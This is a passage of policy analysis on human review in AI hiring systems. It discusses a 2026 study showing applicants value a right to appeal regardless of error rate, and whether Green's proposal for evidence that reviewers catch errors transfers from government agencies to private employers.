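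Human involvement may also matter to applicants for reasons other than accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between hypothetical hiring systems with error rates from 10 to 30 per cent. They valued a right to appeal about equally at every error rate, even though appeals could correct more errors at higher rates. This supports keeping a right to human review even if it corrects few decisions. It also gives some support to Green's concern, because applicants may accept a bad system more readily if a person is involved, even if that person doesn't catch its mistakes.

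Green's proposal was written for government agencies, and only part of it transfers easily to private companies. A bank supervisor or employment regulator could demand evidence that reviewers catch errors, much as the NRC requires evidence that reactor operators can act in time. A public vote on a private employer's software is harder to imagine, so the regulator would have to judge the evidence on applicants' behalf.
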